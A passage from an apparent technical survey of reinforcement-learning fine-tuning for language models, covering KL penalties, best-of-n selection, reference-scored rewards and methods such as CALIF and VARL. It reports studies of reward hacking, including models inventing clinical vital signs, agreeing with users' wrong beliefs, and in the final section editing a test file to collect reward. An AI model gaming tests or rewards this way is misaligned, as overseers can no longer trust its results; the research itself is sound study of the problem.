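These settings are safe only if the algorithm doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation afterwards. If it does, a team can avoid the problem by turning off the division, adding the penalty after normalisation, or using a loss term with the correct gradient. VeRL offers such a loss term, which Yao and colleagues call "k3+". It reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2, so the logged number and the update each come from a suitable estimator. A sensible KL curve in the logs doesn't show that the penalty is working, since code can log an accurate k3 while training on a term that doesn't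 restrain the model.

When a run reuses samples, the code should multiply a KL loss by the importance weight and let gradients flow through that weight. The sampling probabilities should come from the software that generated the responses. DeepSeek warns that generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical model weights.

A team can check the gradient directly with the worked token. With probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20, fresh samples and β = 1, the penalty's weight on ∇log π should be −2.30, apart from any constant that averages out. A weight of −9 indicates plain k3 in the loss, and 6.70 indicates k3 in the reward. To test the whole system, which takes longer, the team can set the task reward to zero, start the policy some distance from the reference model, and check that the divergence falls during training. When Tang and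 Munos ran this test on a small problem with 100 possible responses, k1 in the loss made the divergence rise because the policy drifted at random.

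## Selecting responses by score: best-of-n and reward thresholds

Fine-tuning a model on its own high-scoring responses can keep it close to its starting point without a KL penalty. The model already produces these responses with some probability, and for common selection rules a short formula gives the distance between the distribution of selected responses and the model's original distribution.

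### The procedure

In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a scorer grades them, a rule selects some, and the team fine-tunes the model on the selected responses by ordinary supervised learning. The team then repeats these steps. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, at a sampling temperature (a setting for randomness) between 0.7 and 1.0.

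*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the highest-reward response to each prompt, fine-tunes the current model on these responses, and repeats the process until the reward stops rising. Generation, scoring and training run separately, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four. Also in 2023, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs.

Teams use several selection rules. The distances below are KL divergences of the kept responses from the model that produced them.

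| Rule | What it keeps for each prompt | Distance in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Best of n | The highest-scoring of n responses | At most ln n − (n−1)/n |
| Top k of n | The k highest-scoring of n responses | At most ln(n/k) |
| Top fraction q | Responses above the score that a fraction q reaches | ln(1/q) |
| Fixed threshold | Every response that reaches a set score | ln(1/q), where q is the share that reaches it |
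| Rising threshold | The same, with a higher score each round | ln(1/q) for the last threshold |
| Pass/fail check | Every correct response | ln(1/pass rate) |

A fixed threshold therefore shifts the data by different amounts on different prompts. Selection produces a KL divergence of 0.11 nats on a prompt where 90% of responses pass, and 4.6 nats on one where 1% pass. For a given n, best-of-n has the same upper bound on KL divergence for every prompt.

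Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the model on randomly chosen responses from the same pool as a control. If the model trained on the selected responses doesn't beat it, either the scores are uninformative or the samples offer too little to choose from.

### Where the distances come from

If a fraction q of the responses pass the threshold, discarding the others divides the probability of each remaining response by q. Every kept response then has a log-ratio of ln(1/q), so the average is also ln(1/q), which is the threshold formula.

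For best-of-n, let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. If no two responses have equal scores, the winner of n draws ranks below u only when all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating this shows that selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

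KL = ln n + (n−1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n−1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n over the winners.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers have used as an exact result, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

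The formula is accurate when every individual response is improbable. Its error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, this bound is about 0.0005 nats. Long, varied answers meet the condition, but short factual ones often don't. When Beirami and colleagues tested a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was far off once n reached about 20. The error bound also assumes that no two responses have the same score. With a pass/fail check, which gives only two scores, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model can't exceed ln(1/pass rate), however varied the responses are.

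With a reward threshold, the number of draws alone gives an unbiased estimate of the distance. If the first passing response comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), so a pass on the fifth draw gives 2.08 nats. Single estimates are noisy, but an auditor who has only the sampling logs can average them over many prompts.

### Distance, win rate and sampling cost

The next table compares the selection rules, assuming continuous scores. The win rate is the chance that a kept response outscores a fresh response from the same model. It is n/(n+1) for best-of-n and 1 − q/2 for keeping the top fraction q. Selection and the win rate use the same scorer, so the win rate measures only proxy reward.

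| Rule | Draws per kept response | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Top 4 of 16 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Top 25% | 4 | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| Top 16% | 6.3 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |

With four draws per kept response, a threshold gives the highest win rate and the largest divergence. At 1.84 nats, best-of-16 has a higher win rate than a threshold with the same divergence but needs two and a half times as many draws. A threshold keeps a response that barely passes as readily as the best one, whereas best-of-n favours the highest-scoring responses. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that, in general, best-of-n gives more improvement for a given divergence, while thresholds give more for a given amount of computation.

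Best-of-n has nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the reference model. If the reward is the rank u, the KL-penalised optimum has a win rate of 0.9413 at 1.84 nats, compared with 0.9412 for best-of-16 at the same divergence.

The four responses from the earlier example show what happens with a few likely outputs and tied scores. Responses A to D have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 2, and the first row of the table gives their probabilities under the reference model. For the last column, we again suppose that the scorer is wrong about C, which is really worth 0.

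| Rule | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL (nats) | True reward if C is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Best of 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Threshold of 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Best of 16 | 0.00002 | 0.028 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 1.97 | 1.47 | 0.51 |
| Threshold of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.50 |

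The formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, but the true divergence is 0.56. The gap widens as n grows, and at n = 64 the formula gives 3.17 nats, while the true value has levelled off at 1.61. Best-of-16 almost exactly reproduces the KL-penalised target at β = 0.25.

A threshold of 1 has the highest true reward in the table, because it uses the scorer only to reject A and doesn't favour C over B. It does, however, earn less proxy reward than best-of-4 and has a larger divergence. A low threshold can be sensible when a scorer reliably identifies bad responses but can't rank good ones.

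### Selection as a KL penalty on a reshaped reward

There is also a selection rule that samples exactly from the KL-penalised optimum. Draw a response from the reference model and keep it with probability

exp( (r − r_max) / β ),

where r_max is the highest possible reward. The kept responses then have probabilities proportional to ρ · exp(r/β), which is the target distribution. With β = 1 in the four-response example, the rule keeps A 13.5% of the time, B 36.8%, and C and D always. It keeps 37.8% of draws overall, or one in 2.6.

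This works well here because top scores are common, but in practice the highest possible reward is often far above a typical one. If typical responses score 5 points below the maximum and β = 0.5, the rule keeps about one in 22,000 of them. A learned reward model may also have no known maximum. Setting r_max too high is safe but requires more draws. At β = 0.25, setting it one point too high multiplies the number by 55.

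Practical rules avoid this waste by always keeping a fixed share of the samples. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, show that these rules still solve a KL-penalised problem exactly, but with a different reward. They use the result, under the name GRAFT, to train image and molecule generators, but the argument applies to any model that can produce samples. Let a(y) be the average chance that the rule keeps response y when y is among the samples. The kept responses have probabilities proportional to ρ(y) · a(y). This is the target distribution for the reshaped reward

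r̂(y) = β · ln a(y).

For a threshold, the reshaped reward is zero for every response that passes and minus infinity for the rest. For best-of-n, it is β · (n−1) · ln u, where u is again the response's rank. With n = 16, the reshaped reward is −0.15β at the 99th percentile, −1.6β at the 90th and −10.4β at the median. Best-of-n therefore penalises a median response heavily but barely distinguishes between responses near the top.

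Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, so an extremely high score has no effect beyond putting its response first. Doubling every score also has no effect, whereas it would change a run with a fixed β. Dong and colleagues make this point about scaling for RAFT, and suggest that ranking also copes better with noisy rewards.

Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. In the earlier heavy-tail example, the policy made one-in-a-million responses 10,000 times as likely. Best-of-16 would raise them to at most 16 in a million. The earlier bound on reward errors, C · √L, also becomes useful, because C is 2.9 for best-of-16, compared with at least 148 for a policy 10 nats from its reference model. These limits hold for the text selected in one round, but a network fine-tuned on that text can generalise in ways the selection rule doesn't control.

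### Repeated rounds

Divergence from the original model grows quickly over several rounds. Suppose the model learns the winners' distribution exactly. A response that ranks at quantile u among the original model's outputs then ranks at uⁿ among the new model's, so a second round of best-of-n is equivalent to best-of-n² from the original model. Three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-64 but need 12 draws per kept response in total instead of 64. The ceiling on the divergence rises from 0.64 nats after one round to 3.17 after three. Keeping the top fraction q for k rounds gives a divergence of k · ln(1/q).

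With a fixed threshold, every response passes after one round of perfect learning, so a second round changes nothing. Raising the threshold each round keeps changing the model, and in theory the result is exactly the same as applying the final threshold once. Raising it in stages takes fewer samples. If one response in 1,000 reaches the final score, keeping one takes about 1,000 draws. With three thresholds, each passed by one in ten of the current model's responses, keeping one response per round takes about 30 draws in total.

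Real networks learn only approximately, so repeated rounds also accumulate accidental changes. To limit these, Dong and colleagues offer the option of ranking responses by r − β · log(π/ρ), where ρ is the original model, instead of by reward alone. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) sample 16 responses, fine-tune on the best one, and add β times the forward KL from the original model to the loss. They found that this term lowered the reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking, which they measured by how similar the model's outputs became.

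A team can also keep a trained model's responses and discard its weights. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report from Tencent on a vision-language model for robots, describes sampling responses from a policy trained by reinforcement learning and fine-tuning the earlier pretrained checkpoint on the selected ones. The developers did this because the policy's outputs had become narrow by the end of reinforcement learning. Restarting from the checkpoint removes accidental changes to the weights, but the model relearns any habit that appears in the selected text.

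### What the selected set contains

Tencent's recipe samples four responses to each question and requires the final answer's reward to reach a task-specific threshold, which is needed because many of the rewards are continuous. For a predicted box around an object, the reward is the area shared with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For a predicted point, the reward falls steadily with distance from the correct point. Two more checks follow, one on the reasoning and one on agreement between answers. The team fine-tuned on the roughly one million examples that remained, together with ordinary question-and-answer data.

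For *DeepSeek-R1*, the team sampled several responses per prompt from the checkpoint after the first stage of reinforcement learning and kept only the correct ones. Where no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek's V3 model compared it with the known solution. Of the roughly 627,000 reasoning examples, 97% were mathematics or code, and the other 20,500 or so were logic puzzles or science. The team added about 178,000 general examples, such as writing and translation, mostly from an existing pipeline.

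#### Easy prompts

If a team keeps every correct response, easy prompts contribute more training examples than hard ones. With 16 responses sampled per prompt, a prompt with a 90% pass rate contributes about 14 examples. One with a 5% pass rate contributes 0.8 on average, and none 44% of the time. Much of the training then repeats what the model can already do.

Ranking responses across the whole dataset causes a similar problem. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, choosing the five highest-scoring responses overall drops one prompt and takes two responses from another, while choosing the best response to each prompt keeps all five prompts. Scores for different prompts also may not be comparable, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Selecting within each prompt, or limiting the number of examples per prompt,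 avoids both problems.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMind*, first sort prompts by difficulty, using several answers from the model to each one. A prompt is easy if every answer is right, hard if none is, and uncertain otherwise. The fine-tuning set contains the uncertain prompts and a limited share of the easy ones, 349,000 examples in all. They save the hard prompts for reinforcement learning, where the code returns them to a queue after a failed attempt. The code also samples more prompts from task types that rarely produce a mix of right and wrong answers. It samples four times as many from a type where 20% of prompts produce a mix as from a type where 80% do. The final model averaged 70.02% on 18 benchmarks, but this score reflects the whole pipeline, including a new reinforcement-learning algorithm.

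#### Repeated solutions

Selection by score keeps duplicates, so a common solution dominates the training set. Anil and colleagues propose keeping one copy of each distinct correct solution. In the four-response example, a threshold of 2 keeps C and D in the ratio 3:1. In 20 draws, C appears at least once 96% of the time and D 64%, so keeping one copy of each changes the ratio to 1.5:1. The divergence rises slightly, from 1.61 to 1.66 nats, because the kept set no longer matches the reference model's 3:1 ratio.

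Anil and colleagues applied this rule to molecules, where a program can check whether two structures match. Applying it to text requires a looser definition of a match, because two proofs may differ in every sentence and still use the same idea. A filter that compares wording would keep both.

#### Correct answers with bad reasoning

Checking the final answer doesn't verify the reasoning that led to it. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random gets at least one of four responses right 68% of the time, and fine-tuning on that correct response teaches the model to invent reasoning. Tencent therefore had a language model grade each reasoning trace for coherence, repetition and use of the image, and preferred questions on which the four responses agreed. If at least three of the four responses had to be correct, a guessing model would pass only 5% of the time.

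However, requiring agreement conflicts with the goal of keeping hard prompts. A model that solves a four-option question a quarter of the time produces the same pattern of answers as one that guesses. Even at a true success rate of 50%, the three-of-four rule would discard the question 69% of the time. The reasoning check matters most for hard questions, where agreement can't distinguish solving from guessing.

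Correct responses can also be unpleasant to read, so DeepSeek removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Each filter adds to the distance by reducing q, the share of responses that pass every check.

### Training on winners only

Rejection sampling discards failures, while GRPO and PPO also use them, by making low-scoring responses less likely. With a pass/fail reward, keeping every correct response and discarding the rest still gives the right direction on average for a single update on fresh samples. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of r · ∇log π, and a wrong response has r = 0, so it contributes nothing. Subtracting the pass rate p from every reward gives correct responses a weight of 1 − p and wrong ones −p, but the average gradient stays the same.

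Including the failures reduces noise, most of all on easy prompts. At a pass rate of 10%, the mean squared weight is 0.10 with winners only and 0.09 with both. At 90%, the figures are 0.90 and 0.09. If all the sampled responses are correct, subtracting the average score leaves no update, while winners-only training raises the probability of the responses that happened to be sampled and lowers that of equally good ones that weren't. This drift averages to zero but accumulates, much like the noise from k1 in the loss. Limiting the share of easy prompts should therefore remove much of the disadvantage of winners-only training.

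In longer training on the same samples, fine-tuning only on high-scoring responses is more stable than also training against low-scoring ones. A response's log-probability can't rise above zero, because a probability can't exceed one, but it can fall without limit, so methods that also use low-scoring responses need clipping or a similar restraint.

Mukobi and colleagues compared SuperHF with PPO on LLaMA-7B, using the same reward model. Across about 100 runs with varied settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and 15% raised the reward. None of the SuperHF runs diverged, and 85% raised the reward. GPT-4 rated the two methods' best models about equally good. The comparison is better evidence about ease of use than about the value of training on low-scoring responses, because a PPO setup that fails in most runs is a weak baseline and SuperHF also differed in its loss and its KL term.

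Recent recipes alternate between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected responses. DeepSeek and Tencent both used reinforcement learning to find better responses, fine-tuned on a filtered set of them, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

### Rejecting samples to repair the scorer

Selection can't correct a scorer's mistakes, and it concentrates the training data on responses that the scorer overrates. Checking the scorer on typical outputs may not reveal the problem, because overrated responses are rare before selection. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) use rejection sampling to choose which outputs an expert should label. Their method, *envelope sampling*, runs before the final training and corrects the scorer instead of filtering the training set.

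The team first trains a model against the uncorrected judge, which makes overrated outputs more likely to appear. The team then samples from this model and keeps each output with a probability that depends on s, the model's probability of producing it. The chance of keeping an output is close to 1 when s is very small and about exp(−S/β) when s is close to 1, where S is the largest gap in the judge's errors that the team wants to allow for. Experts label the kept outputs, the team corrects the judge, and training restarts from the original model.

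Dandapanthula and colleagues derive the rule from a worst-case bound on the loss in true penalised reward. The bound multiplies the corrected judge's error on the labelled distribution by the largest ratio between the probability any plausible final policy gives an output and the probability that distribution gives it. To make this ratio as small as possible, they use an "envelope" distribution, which takes the highest probability any plausible policy would give each output and rescales these values to sum to one. By their formula, nearly every output passes when s is far below exp(−S/β), as it is for most long texts unless S/β is very large. The method then comes close to labelling ordinary samples from the exploited model. They report that the reweighting matters when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts.

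In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge graded them for completeness. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, even invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, and another model used the labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. The table shows the results after 128 training updates.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
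|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected on typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The second experiment used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief, with a judge that rewarded agreement. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first and 37.7% after optimisation against the uncorrected judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers still left the error after optimisation above 33%, while using 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. Typical sampling rarely produced the wrong answers that the judge overrated. It took more than 14,000 draws to label every answer in the set this way, compared with 450 from the envelope.

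The trivia result is close to a best case, because the researchers allowed only two answers per question and computed the optimised policy exactly. The clinical result is more realistic, but it relies on a language model in place of physicians, and the improvement in quality over the untrained model is tiny. The method also needs an additional training run against the faulty judge. A team that already selects by score can apply the same idea without this run by having experts label some of the responses it keeps, since any overrated responses will be more common among them than in the original samples.

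## Choosing reference outputs to score against

Instead of using a fixed threshold, a team can give each response credit based on how it compares with a reference output. A good response that differs from the reference can then receive less credit than it deserves.

### Gold answers

For a problem with a known solution, the reference can be that solution, the *gold answer* y*. The reward is

r(x, y) = 1 if y ≡ y*, and 0 otherwise,

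where ≡ means that the checker treats the two as equivalent.

An overly strict checker rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. If the gold answer is 1/2 and the checker compares text, 0.5 scores zero. In the earlier four-response example, suppose C and D are both correct but the checker accepts only C. As β shrinks, the target becomes C alone, 1.90 nats from the reference model, instead of a 3:1 mixture of C and D at 1.61 nats, so the policy loses D only because of how it is written.

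A looser checker accepts more good answers, but it doesn't measure anything outside the tested property. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair faulty Python programs and rewarded them for passing tests. They prompted the models not to rewrite the code from scratch, but the models learned to do so anyway, since a small repair and a complete replacement earn the same reward if both pass.

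### Subtracting a reference score

Many requests have no single right answer. A reward model can then score the new response and a reference response to the same prompt, and training can use the difference. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) describes a simple version. Before reinforcement learning, the team samples several responses to each prompt from the supervised model and stores their scores. During training, the reward is

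r(x, y) − the average stored score for prompt x.

Subtracting the reference output's score corrects for prompts on which most responses score high or low. Suppose a reward model gives ordinary travel advice a 4 and ordinary legal advice a −1. A travel answer that scores 3 then gets an adjusted reward of −1 because it is worse than usual, while a legal answer that scores 1 gets an adjusted reward of 2 because it is better than usual.

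Subtracting the reference score takes the same amount from every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the optimal policy under the KL penalty. It therefore doesn't rule out good answers or prevent reward hacking. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports no improvement over the raw reward from subtraction alone. Subtraction can make PPO's updates less noisy, but it has no effect in GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average reward, so the reference score cancels.

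### Rewards that level off above the reference

A reference score becomes more useful when the reward stops growing much above it. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that people prefer response y to a reference response as

σ( r(x, y) − r_ref ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The *sigmoid* function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. The table compares three rewards that a team could build from the same difference.

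| Chance of beating the reference | Difference in score | Logarithm of the chance | The chance itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.30 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

The raw difference rises by about 2.3 between 99% and 99.9%, nearly as much as between 1% and 10%. People would hardly notice the improvement from 99% to 99.9%, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably. The logarithm also rises by 2.3 between 1% and 10%, but by only 0.009 between 99% and 99.9%.

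Wang and colleagues recommend the logarithm, and derive it from a definition of the goal. Call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference response. The aim is to sample from the original model as it would write if all its responses were good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to

ρ(y|x) · P(y is good).

With β = 1 and a reward of log P(y is good), the KL-penalised target is the distribution that rejection sampling would produce by keeping each response with a probability equal to its chance of beating the reference output. At β = 1, raising that chance from 99% to 99.9% makes a response ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under log P(y is good). At β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.1.

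The method also gives a principled way to combine rewards. If the judgements are independent, adding the transformed rewards gives the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in every respect. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed reward raises the balanced answer's probability relative to the other's by a factor of 1.8.

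The reference has to suit the prompt. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each training prompt and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference score. Policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence compared, and relied less on shortcuts such as formatting everything as a list or telling the user to consult a professional. The transformation made results worse when every prompt had the same reference score. Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across prompts, so the same score may be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

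Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the chance itself as the reward, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR). They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared it with the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. After one pass through the data, the win rate, adjusted for response length, was 70.8% with PAR, 47.6% with Wang and colleagues' logarithm and 0.1% with the raw reward. One policy trained on raw rewards was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but it described Caribbean beaches at length and gave no comparison. PAR worked about as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten.

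The poor result for the logarithm conflicts with Wang and colleagues' own experiments. The logarithm has no lower limit, so very bad responses still produce large negative rewards, which can destabilise PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future reward. The two studies also used different models, data and KL coefficients, so we can't tell from them which function is better. PAR's benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% when training on raw rewards. It also fell with PAR, but ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, raw rewards gave a slightly better final result.

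A bounded reward also doesn't prevent the policy from favouring the highest scores when the KL penalty is weak. With the coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their main experiments, the ideal policy still multiplies the odds of a response with a 99% chance of beating the reference, relative to one with a 90% chance, by e^18, or about 66 million. They found that the reward model's predicted chances stopped tracking an independent judge's preferences above about 80%. Because a bounded reward levels off, the policy approaches these unreliable scores more slowly, which leaves more time to stop the run, but training still rewards reaching them.

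Scoring against a reference can also weaken the incentive to produce very good answers. A response far better than the reference earns almost no more reward than one that is clearly better, so training does little to push the policy toward it. With a low reference, this happens early, when the policy still has much to improve. If the reference is very high, the log-transformed reward behaves like the raw reward and no longer limits the gain from very high scores.

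### Likelihood bounds from the model's own responses

A reference response can also supply a likelihood instead of a score. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers or putting an emoji after each sentence. The program doesn't check whether the response answers the request. Given one request alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. With the five-number constraint added, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but got a quality rating of 2.00.

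Training on the check makes such failures more common. The problem becomes clear when we write x for the request, c for the constraints, and apply Bayes' rule:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x).

The program's reward stands in for the first factor, which measures whether the response satisfies the constraints. It leaves out the second factor, which measures how natural the response is as an answer to the request alone.

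Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), adds a measure of the missing factor. Let ℓ(y) be the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives to a response when it sees only the request. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The value of ℓ for the constrained response becomes the lower bound L, and its value for the unconstrained one becomes the upper bound U. If v is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies, its reward is

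| Likelihood of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| ℓ(y) below L | v |
| ℓ(y) from L to U | v + 0.1 if v is above zero, otherwise 0 |
| ℓ(y) above U | 0 |

A response below L may answer the request less well than the original model did, so it gets credit for the constraints but no bonus. A response above U is more predictable than the model's natural answer, which can be a sign of repetition, so it gets zero reward. If L exceeds U, responses up to U keep the ordinary reward and those above U get zero.

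Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They tested them on IFBench, a set of requests with checkable constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well the responses answered the requests. Averaged over the five settings, the results were:

| | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
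|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Trained on the program's reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction but avoided the loss of quality. The difference in quality was largest on prompts where the original model failed the check and the trained one passed, with a drop of 2.05 points under ordinary training and 0.28 under CALIF. On three other benchmarks, which use written criteria to grade a wider range of requirements, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for ordinary training.

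Experiments with the smallest model, without written reasoning, show why the method needs both bounds.

| | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality | Average ℓ(y) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program's reward only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
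| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Without the lower bound, the policy produced very short responses that satisfied the constraints but did little else. When the bonus simply grew with likelihood, the policy learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. This is another case of reward hacking, in which the reference model's probabilities are the flawed score.

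A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same balance. Yoon and colleagues trained the smallest model on the program's reward with β values from 0 to 0.05. At β = 0.05, quality returned to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. One difference is that CALIF scores each response as an answer to the request without the constraints, while the KL penalty compares the policy with how the original model responds to the constrained prompt, so it also discourages changes the policy needs to satisfy the constraints.

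CALIF adds little computation, since it needs at most one more pass of the reference model over each response. A language-model judge takes more computation but can measure quality directly. In two of the settings, Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood bonus with one based on a judge's score. Judge rewards gave higher quality in three of four comparisons, though the judges used the same grading instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF satisfied more constraints in all four.

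The bounds also exclude some good responses. U comes from a single sample, so by symmetry another natural answer to the plain request would exceed it about half the time. If a constraint hardly affects the wording, many good responses could earn zero. A correct but unusual answer may fall below L and miss the bonus. L can also be misleading if the original model ignored a hard constraint, because its response reads more naturally than one that follows the constraint. Yoon and colleagues found similar results when they estimated wider and narrower bounds from eight samples each, so sampling noise doesn't seem to be a serious problem on average. The method still assumes that the original model answers plain requests well.

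### Human demonstrations

Human-written responses can demonstrate skills that are hard to score, such as repairing code without disturbing the rest of it. In supervised fine-tuning on these responses, the model learns only from text that people wrote, so at test time its own small errors can lead it into unfamiliar text and accumulate. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human stories, its stories superficially resembled them but became repetitive and lost coherence.

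Their alternative, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), trains two models together. A *discriminator* learns to distinguish human responses from the policy's, and the policy earns

r(x, y) = [1 if y passes the check, otherwise 0] · D(y),

where D(y) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote y. An incorrect response earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator trains on human responses and on policy responses that pass the check, so it can't succeed just by spotting errors. It keeps learning as the policy changes.

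The discriminator usually receives selected features of a response, not the whole response. For code, Damani and colleagues removed the reasoning that came before the program. For stories, another model summarised the plot, style and tone, because a discriminator that received whole stories relied heavily on their length and made training unstable.

If a feature z appears in a share h(z) of human responses and a share π(z) of the policy's passing responses, the best possible discriminator gives

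D(z) = h(z) / ( h(z) + π(z) ).

An ominous tone appeared in about 10% of the human stories and more than half of those from a policy trained on a judge's preferences alone. At shares of 10% and 50%, D is 0.17, so ominous stories would earn little. As the policy writes fewer of them, D rises, reaching 0.5 when the shares match. The expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average of D over passing responses. With an ideal discriminator, that average is

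½ − ¼ · Σ ( h(z) − π(z) )² / ( h(z) + π(z) ),

which is highest when the two distributions agree. Using D directly also keeps every reward between 0 and 1. If the reward were the log-odds of D instead, a correct response that looked artificial could earn less than an incorrect one.

In the program-repair task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone, while its edits stayed close in size to human ones. In the story task, a language-model judge compared each story with a human one, and VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's preferences alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but about 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

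Damani and colleagues tested reward hacking with Countdown-Code, a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the model must return its solution along with the unchanged test file. The reward is computed by running the returned test file, so a model can earn it by editing the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, and 10% of them contained this hack. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these demonstrations, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning at β values of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. All three runs ended with hacking rates above 96%, compared with 1% for VARL. VARL also raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a model trained with a test file it couldn't alter.

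The researchers argue that a KL penalty misses properties of whole responses because it works token by token. A hacked response can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one, so its divergence stays low, while a discriminator that evaluates the whole output soon detects the hack. VARL's hacking rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back, as this explanation predicts.

The weakness of the penalties probably matters as much. Summed over a whole response, the penalty does increase when the policy hacks, but only according to how rare the hack was before. If the fine-tuned model hacked 1% of the time, the KL divergence of a policy that always hacked could be as little as ln(100), or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty would be 0.046, against a possible reward of 1. β would have to be above about 0.17 before constant hacking scored worse than leaving the model unchanged,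 and a penalty that strong would also restrain honest improvement. The experiment therefore shows that small KL penalties fail to prevent a hack that requires little divergence, but not that every KL penalty would fail.

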